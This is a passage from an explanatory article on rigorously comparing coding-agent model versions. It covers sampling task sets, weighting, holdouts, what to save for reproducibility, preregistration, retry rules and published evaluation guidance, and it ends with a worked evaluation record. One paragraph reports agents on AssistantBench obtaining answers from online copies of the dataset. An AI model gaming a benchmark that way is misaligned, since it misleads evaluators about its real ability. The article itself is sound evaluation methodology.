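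Slinko and colleagues agree that no benchmark can represent everyone. The public collections of sessions that they examined differ from JetBrains's data and from one another, and in two of them users mostly told the agent to run things. Their reply is that a benchmark should name one group of users and match it. They score the match from 0 to 100 as

100 × (*S*_L × *S*_T × *S*_R)^(1/3),

where the three terms measure how closely the benchmark agrees with real sessions in length, in kinds of message and in the order of those kinds. Each term is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Splitting the SWE-Bench Pro issues gave a score of 59.6, and adding questions about the repository raised it to 77.8.

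A good match on these three features doesn't guarantee a match in language, code size or difficulty. The adapted benchmark still lacks planning and review, because nobody can reliably grade them automatically. Even so, the reply answers the objection for most practical purposes, because a team choosing a version has only one use to represent. Once a benchmark's developers state its target use, others can also check how far it falls short.

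### Building a task set from recent work

A team can apply the same idea to its own records, taking the steps in this order.

1. **Define the sampling frame**, the full list of work from which the tasks will come. It might cover everything that one department did from January to June. Merged code changes omit questions, reviews and abandoned attempts, while agent logs omit work that people never gave to an agent, so the list should combine both with the issue tracker. The team should draw tasks from it at random. If developers volunteer tasks, they may hold some back, as METR's participants did.

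2. **Write down the exclusions before running any agent.** Reasonable grounds include customer secrets, an environment that nobody can rebuild, and a result that nobody can check. The team should count the exclusions by kind of work. If 40% of migrations drop out but only 5% of bug fixes, the remaining migrations are probably the simpler ones.

3. **Divide the list into strata**, which are groups such as bug fixes, features and migrations. Three to six groups are usually enough, since each needs a reasonable number of tasks. Equal numbers from each group give a rare kind enough tasks for a useful estimate.

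4. **Weight each group by its share of the full list**, before exclusions. The team also has to decide whether to count tasks or hours. In the earlier example, suppose a bug fix takes one hour, a feature two and a migration six. Migrations are 30% of the team's tasks but 62% of its hours, and weighting by hours increases A's lead from 1.6 to 5.9 points. Rare but dangerous work, such as commands that delete data, needs a separate test, because its small weight would hide even a serious failure.

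5. **Set aside a holdout**, perhaps a third of each group, that nobody uses to adjust prompts or settings. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks out of public view for a similar reason.

A small holdout can reveal only large differences. With 50 tasks in the same proportions as the team's work, the margin of error is about ±13 points after one run of each version and ±8 after five. A team that can't build more tasks can compare its result with a public benchmark reweighted to its own mix of tasks. If both favour the same version, the team has better grounds for choosing it than either result alone would give.

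Every few months, the team should draw new tasks, recalculate the weights and run both versions on the new tasks. Some of METR's participants said they took on different kinds of work once they had agents, so a new version can change the mix of tasks that the team used to choose it.

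## Recording an evaluation so that others can repeat it

A team that reruns both model versions every few months will eventually find that the vendor has changed or withdrawn one of them. After that, how much anyone can check depends on what the team saved.

Researchers have a poor record of making evaluations repeatable. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and came with supporting materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results.

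### Regrading, rerunning and testing a later version

The cheapest way to repeat an evaluation is to regrade the saved outputs by running the tests again on the agents' patches. This doesn't require the models, so it still works after a vendor withdraws them. Suppose someone regrades all 1,000 patches from versions A and B and again gets 300 and 315 successes. That makes a counting error or an unstable grader unlikely. But a faulty test will give the same wrong verdict again, and regrading provides no evidence that new attempts would produce a similar gap. If some verdicts change, the cause is in the grading. For example, an outside package may have changed, or a test may pass and fail at random on the same code. Even five changed verdicts in 1,000 are worth investigating.

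Rerunning the same configuration produces new attempts, so the scores will differ by chance. In the running example, the gap from one run of each version has a standard error of 1.8 points on the same 500 tasks, and the difference between two such gaps has a standard error of 2.5. If B led by 3 points the first time, it could do anything from trailing by 2 to leading by 8 in the repeat without contradicting the original result. Averaging the two results is therefore more useful than asking whether they match. A repeat outside that range suggests that the service changed, that the record left out a setting, or that one of the evaluations had a fault. Anyone with the weights and the saved harness can rerun an open model for years, but a hosted model can be rerun only while the vendor keeps serving it unchanged.

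The remaining option is to test the same claim on a later version. Suppose a team found that one line in its system prompt raised B's resolve rate, and it tries the line on version C after B is no longer available. If the line helps C too, the finding applies more widely than the team had shown. If it doesn't, the original result may still be right about B, because C may already do what the line asks. Testing a later version can't show whether B was better than A, because that claim is about those two releases.

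### What to save, and why

- The model identifier exactly as the program sent it, the company that served the model, and the dates of the first and last requests. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, tested `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` and `claude-sonnet-5`, and warn that the undated name may later refer to something else. Some vendors also return a fingerprint, a code that changes when the model or its serving setup changes. It can reveal a change, but as Baltes and colleagues note, nobody can go back to an earlier fingerprint. For open weights, a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) identifies the file itself.
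- The harness's commit, which identifies one exact state of its code, and the versions of the libraries that connect it to the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that several harnesses broke when OpenAI removed one request parameter for its o3 and o4-mini models.
- The full prompts, including instruction files and the tool descriptions in the order the harness sent them. The wording and order can affect which tool a model chooses. If a vendor hides its system prompt, the evaluator should at least save the product's version and the date.
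- Every setting, even those left at their defaults, because vendors can change the defaults. A label such as "high" is often not enough. For Anthropic's models, Kapoor and colleagues used a "high" setting that meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI didn't disclose the token budgets behind its settings.
- The machines' memory, processors, time limits and network rules. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later gain came from the model or from a more generous time limit.
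- The task list and the benchmark's revision, with a reason for each excluded task.
- All attempts, including crashes and retries. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Otherwise, a later reader can't distinguish an only run from the best of five.
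- The outcome of every task in every run. Readers need these to calculate the paired interval.
- The transcripts, with token counts. Kapoor and colleagues discovered from their logs that a customer service agent's prompt contained examples taken from the benchmark itself. They had already paid for its runs and had to discard them. Hsu and colleagues lost their transcripts to a technical failure and so couldn't report what their sessions cost. Token counts are also more durable than dollar costs, since the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.
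- The patches and the grader's version. If a language model did the grading, the evaluator should also save its identifier, prompt and replies.

### Exclusions and retries

Retries can change a result more than most settings do. In the running example, B failed 185 tasks. Rerunning each of them once and counting any new passes would add about 40 tasks, or 8 points, to B's score through luck alone. More plausibly, an evaluator who hopes that B is better might rerun only the quarter of its failures that seem odd. That would add about 10 tasks, two thirds of B's lead over A.

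The evaluator should set the retry rule and the list of excluded tasks before the evaluation starts. A sound rule requires a retry only when software outside the agent has logged a cause, such as an error code from the model's server. It applies whether the attempt passed or failed, and it limits the number of retries.

Writing down such decisions in advance is called preregistration, and NAAIMES describes it as best practice. It recommends that evaluators review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. Writing the draft makes them decide beforehand what they would conclude from a gain, a loss or an unclear result.

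Hsu and colleagues tested whether an agent could tell which of its earlier findings about a program still held after the code had changed. Before the runs with Claude Haiku, they registered the main measure, the expected direction and the stopping rule. They chose the exact statistical test only afterwards, and say that this makes the *p*-values not fully confirmatory. For the runs with Claude Sonnet, they registered the test too, and reported that neither prediction reached significance. They also excluded one generated repository because it contained files from an earlier process, and logged the exclusion. Readers can judge each of these decisions because they know which came before the results.

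### What the published guidance covers

Software engineering researchers began writing guidance for studies that use language models soon after the models became common in their field. Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2024) proposed a first general set of guidelines in *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs*, and a vision paper by Sallou and colleagues covered threats to validity. Baltes and 21 co-authors, some of them from Wagner's team, then produced eight guidelines. These require researchers to report the model version, configuration, date and prompts, but in most cases only recommend sharing transcripts and repeating experiments.

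In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). It offers technical staff voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NAAIMES built on the draft in July, although it leaves agents formally out of scope.

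All of this guidance favours identifying the setup precisely and keeping more than a summary score. It differs mainly on repeating runs and on how much to publish. The NIST draft presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five. Kapoor and colleagues publish the logs of all 21,730 attempts. For benchmarks that use agents, Baltes and colleagues recommend sharing transcripts of representative runs. A few such transcripts can show how an agent works, but they could easily miss a leak that affected 5% of attempts.

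Most of this advice is about documenting a single evaluation, with less attention to changes between versions. Baltes and colleagues distinguish seven types of study, which include benchmarking but not following one product through successive releases. They advise reviewers to treat missing version details as a minor correction, but researchers can supply these details only if they recorded them at the time. NAAIMES does ask for results that are comparable across versions and dates, and requires the same grading for both. To detect a degraded service, it suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. This can reveal a badly broken server, but differences in harness and settings would hide a fault that lowers the score by 3 points.

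The record of a comparison between versions also needs to state which differences between the two configurations were intended, the order in which the attempts ran, and how the reference configuration scored at the beginning and end. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline, and the same model can be used in the reference configuration.

### How recent papers handle their own limits

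Many papers on coding agents have a section on threats to validity, often a candid one. But the papers tend to name a threat without measuring its size, even when a modest extra test would be enough to measure it.

Evaluations often have only one observation per condition. Zhao and colleagues kept one final attempt for each task and pairing of model and harness, and acknowledge that they can't estimate how much results vary between runs. This affects one of their main findings, that with Qwen3-Coder-Next the best harness resolved 63 of 100 tasks, while the six harnesses together resolved 79. The harnesses may have complementary strengths, but six attempts with the same harness would also resolve more tasks than one. Running the best harness five more times would have shown how much of the 16-task difference came from extra attempts. This would have added 500 attempts to the study's 1,800.

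Hsu and colleagues also ran each condition once per repository. With Haiku, the method they were testing scored a perfect 1.0 on six repositories and 0.36 on the seventh, and they can't say whether the seventh was harder or the agent was unlucky.

Outcomes still vary at temperature 0, so the setting can't replace repeated runs, though some papers offer it as a remedy for randomness. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of a monitor that watches a coding agent and corrects it, is one example. Its main result doesn't depend on the setting, because the monitored agent resolved 76 more of 300 tasks than the agent alone, far more than chance would produce. The remaining randomness matters more for the paper's smaller comparisons. Removing one of the monitor's two kinds of correction lowered the resolve rate by 4.3 points, which is just under two standard errors if outcomes vary as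 much as in the running example.

Wang and colleagues also argue that contamination can't distort their comparisons, because all the monitors use the same underlying models. That is reasonable for comparisons between monitors, but the unmonitored agent used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the monitor was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI suspects was trained on SWE-bench tasks. If GPT-5.2 had memorized a fix, its advice could have included it. Testing the monitor on tasks newer than GPT-5.2's training data would show how much of the 76-task gain remains.

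Some authors measure the effect of a flaw they report. Hsu and colleagues found that old compiled files in their test repositories revealed an earlier state of the code. They worked out what an agent relying on those files would get right and wrong, then compared this with the two sessions that had used them. The files had lowered those sessions' scores. Because both sessions were in control conditions, the leak made the new method look slightly better than it was. If they had only disclosed the leak, readers would not have known which side it favoured.

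### Ganhotra's audit trail and three objections

Ganhotra proposes a rule for publishers: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would report each score with the results of a manual review of the benchmark, the unstated requirements that its tests assume, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. These items mostly describe the tasks, so a reader comparing model versions would also need the record of each configuration.

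Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5, for example, reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe how the company built or checked the tasks. Readers can't estimate the margin of error without knowing the number of tasks. If outcomes vary as in the running example, the margin would be about ±9 points with 100 tasks and ±3 with 1,000, so the 4.6-point gain could be anything from noise to a clear improvement.

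Auditing a benchmark takes hundreds of hours of skilled work, but one audit can serve everyone who uses the benchmark if the auditors publish a verdict for each task. OpenAI didn't do this for SWE-Bench Pro, so nobody can use its audit to recalculate an older score on the sound tasks alone. Saving the details of a run takes little effort, because software can do it automatically. NAAIMES leaves open which of its practices a small evaluator should put first. A team with little money should start by saving whatever it can't recreate later, such as identifiers, dates, patches and transcripts, because it can still review the tasks next year.

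Confidentiality is a harder problem, because transcripts from private repositories contain the customer's code and vendors may refuse to reveal their system prompts. Baltes and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive parts with placeholders or, if that is impossible, publishing summaries and examples. They also say that researchers may study a product whose inner workings are secret, but must fully disclose their own instruments. By that standard, an evaluation can use a hidden model but not a hidden grader. A company that can't publish a file can publish its checksum, so that an auditor who sees the file later can confirm that nobody has altered it.

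Publishing the details can also make the test less valid. Kapoor and colleagues found eight attempts at AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, in which agents had obtained the correct answer from a copy of the dataset or a paper online. Publishing transcripts and reference solutions gives agents more places to find answers. Hsu and colleagues therefore published their test design, procedure and combined results, but provide the repositories and answers only to people who justify their request. Each copy contains a different canary string, a marker that could identify the leaked copy if it later appeared in a model's output or training data. The marker can't prevent a leak, and controlled access makes checking slower. For private benchmarks, a partial solution that takes less work is to publish every task's outcome under a random number. Readers can then calculate the paired interval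 without learning anything about the tasks.

### A completed record for versions A and B

The record below uses the results of the running example, with one run of each version. The other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does B resolve more tasks than A in the same harness? |
| Plan | Registered 2 November 2026: one run each, paired 95% interval, no interim look at scores |
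| Models | `model-a-2026-03-12` and `model-b-2026-10-05`, vendor's own service, 9–13 November 2026 |
| Intended difference | Model version only |
| Harness | Open source, command line only, release 2.3.1, commit `4f1c9e2` |
| Prompt | Short and untuned, the same for both; full text and tool descriptions saved |
| Settings | Reasoning effort high, temperature 1.0, limit of 200 turns |
| Machines | 4 processors, 16 GB of memory, 3 hours per attempt |
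| Network | Package registries only; later project history removed |
| Tasks | Benchmark release 2.1.0, all 500 tasks; on each, the reference solution passed and an empty patch failed |
| Order | Both versions on each task within an hour, alternating which went first |
| Retry rule | Repeat once after a logged server error; count running out of memory as a failure |
| Attempts | 1,011, of which 11 ended in server errors and were repeated (6 for A, 5 for B); 9 others ran out of memory (4 for A, 5 for B) |
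| Outcomes by task | Both resolved 255, only B 60, only A 45, neither 140 |
| Result | A 300 (60.0%), B 315 (63.0%); gap 3.0 points, 95% interval −1.0 to 7.0, treating tasks as independent |
| Effect of retries | If all 11 repeated attempts count as failures: A 296, B 312 |
| Reference configuration | 251 tasks resolved on 9 November, 247 on 13 November |
| Grading | Test suite of release 2.1.0; all patches regraded on 16 November, no verdict changed |
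| Saved files | Patches, transcripts, token counts and outcomes of all 1,011 attempts |
| Departures from plan | None |
| Not tested | Other harnesses and prompts, training contamination, quality of the patches beyond the tests |
| Conclusion | B resolved 15 more tasks than A in one run each. On similar tasks, with this harness and prompt, the results are compatible with B being anywhere from 1 point worse to 7 points better. They don't establish that B has the higher resolve rate, or that the two versions are equivalent. |
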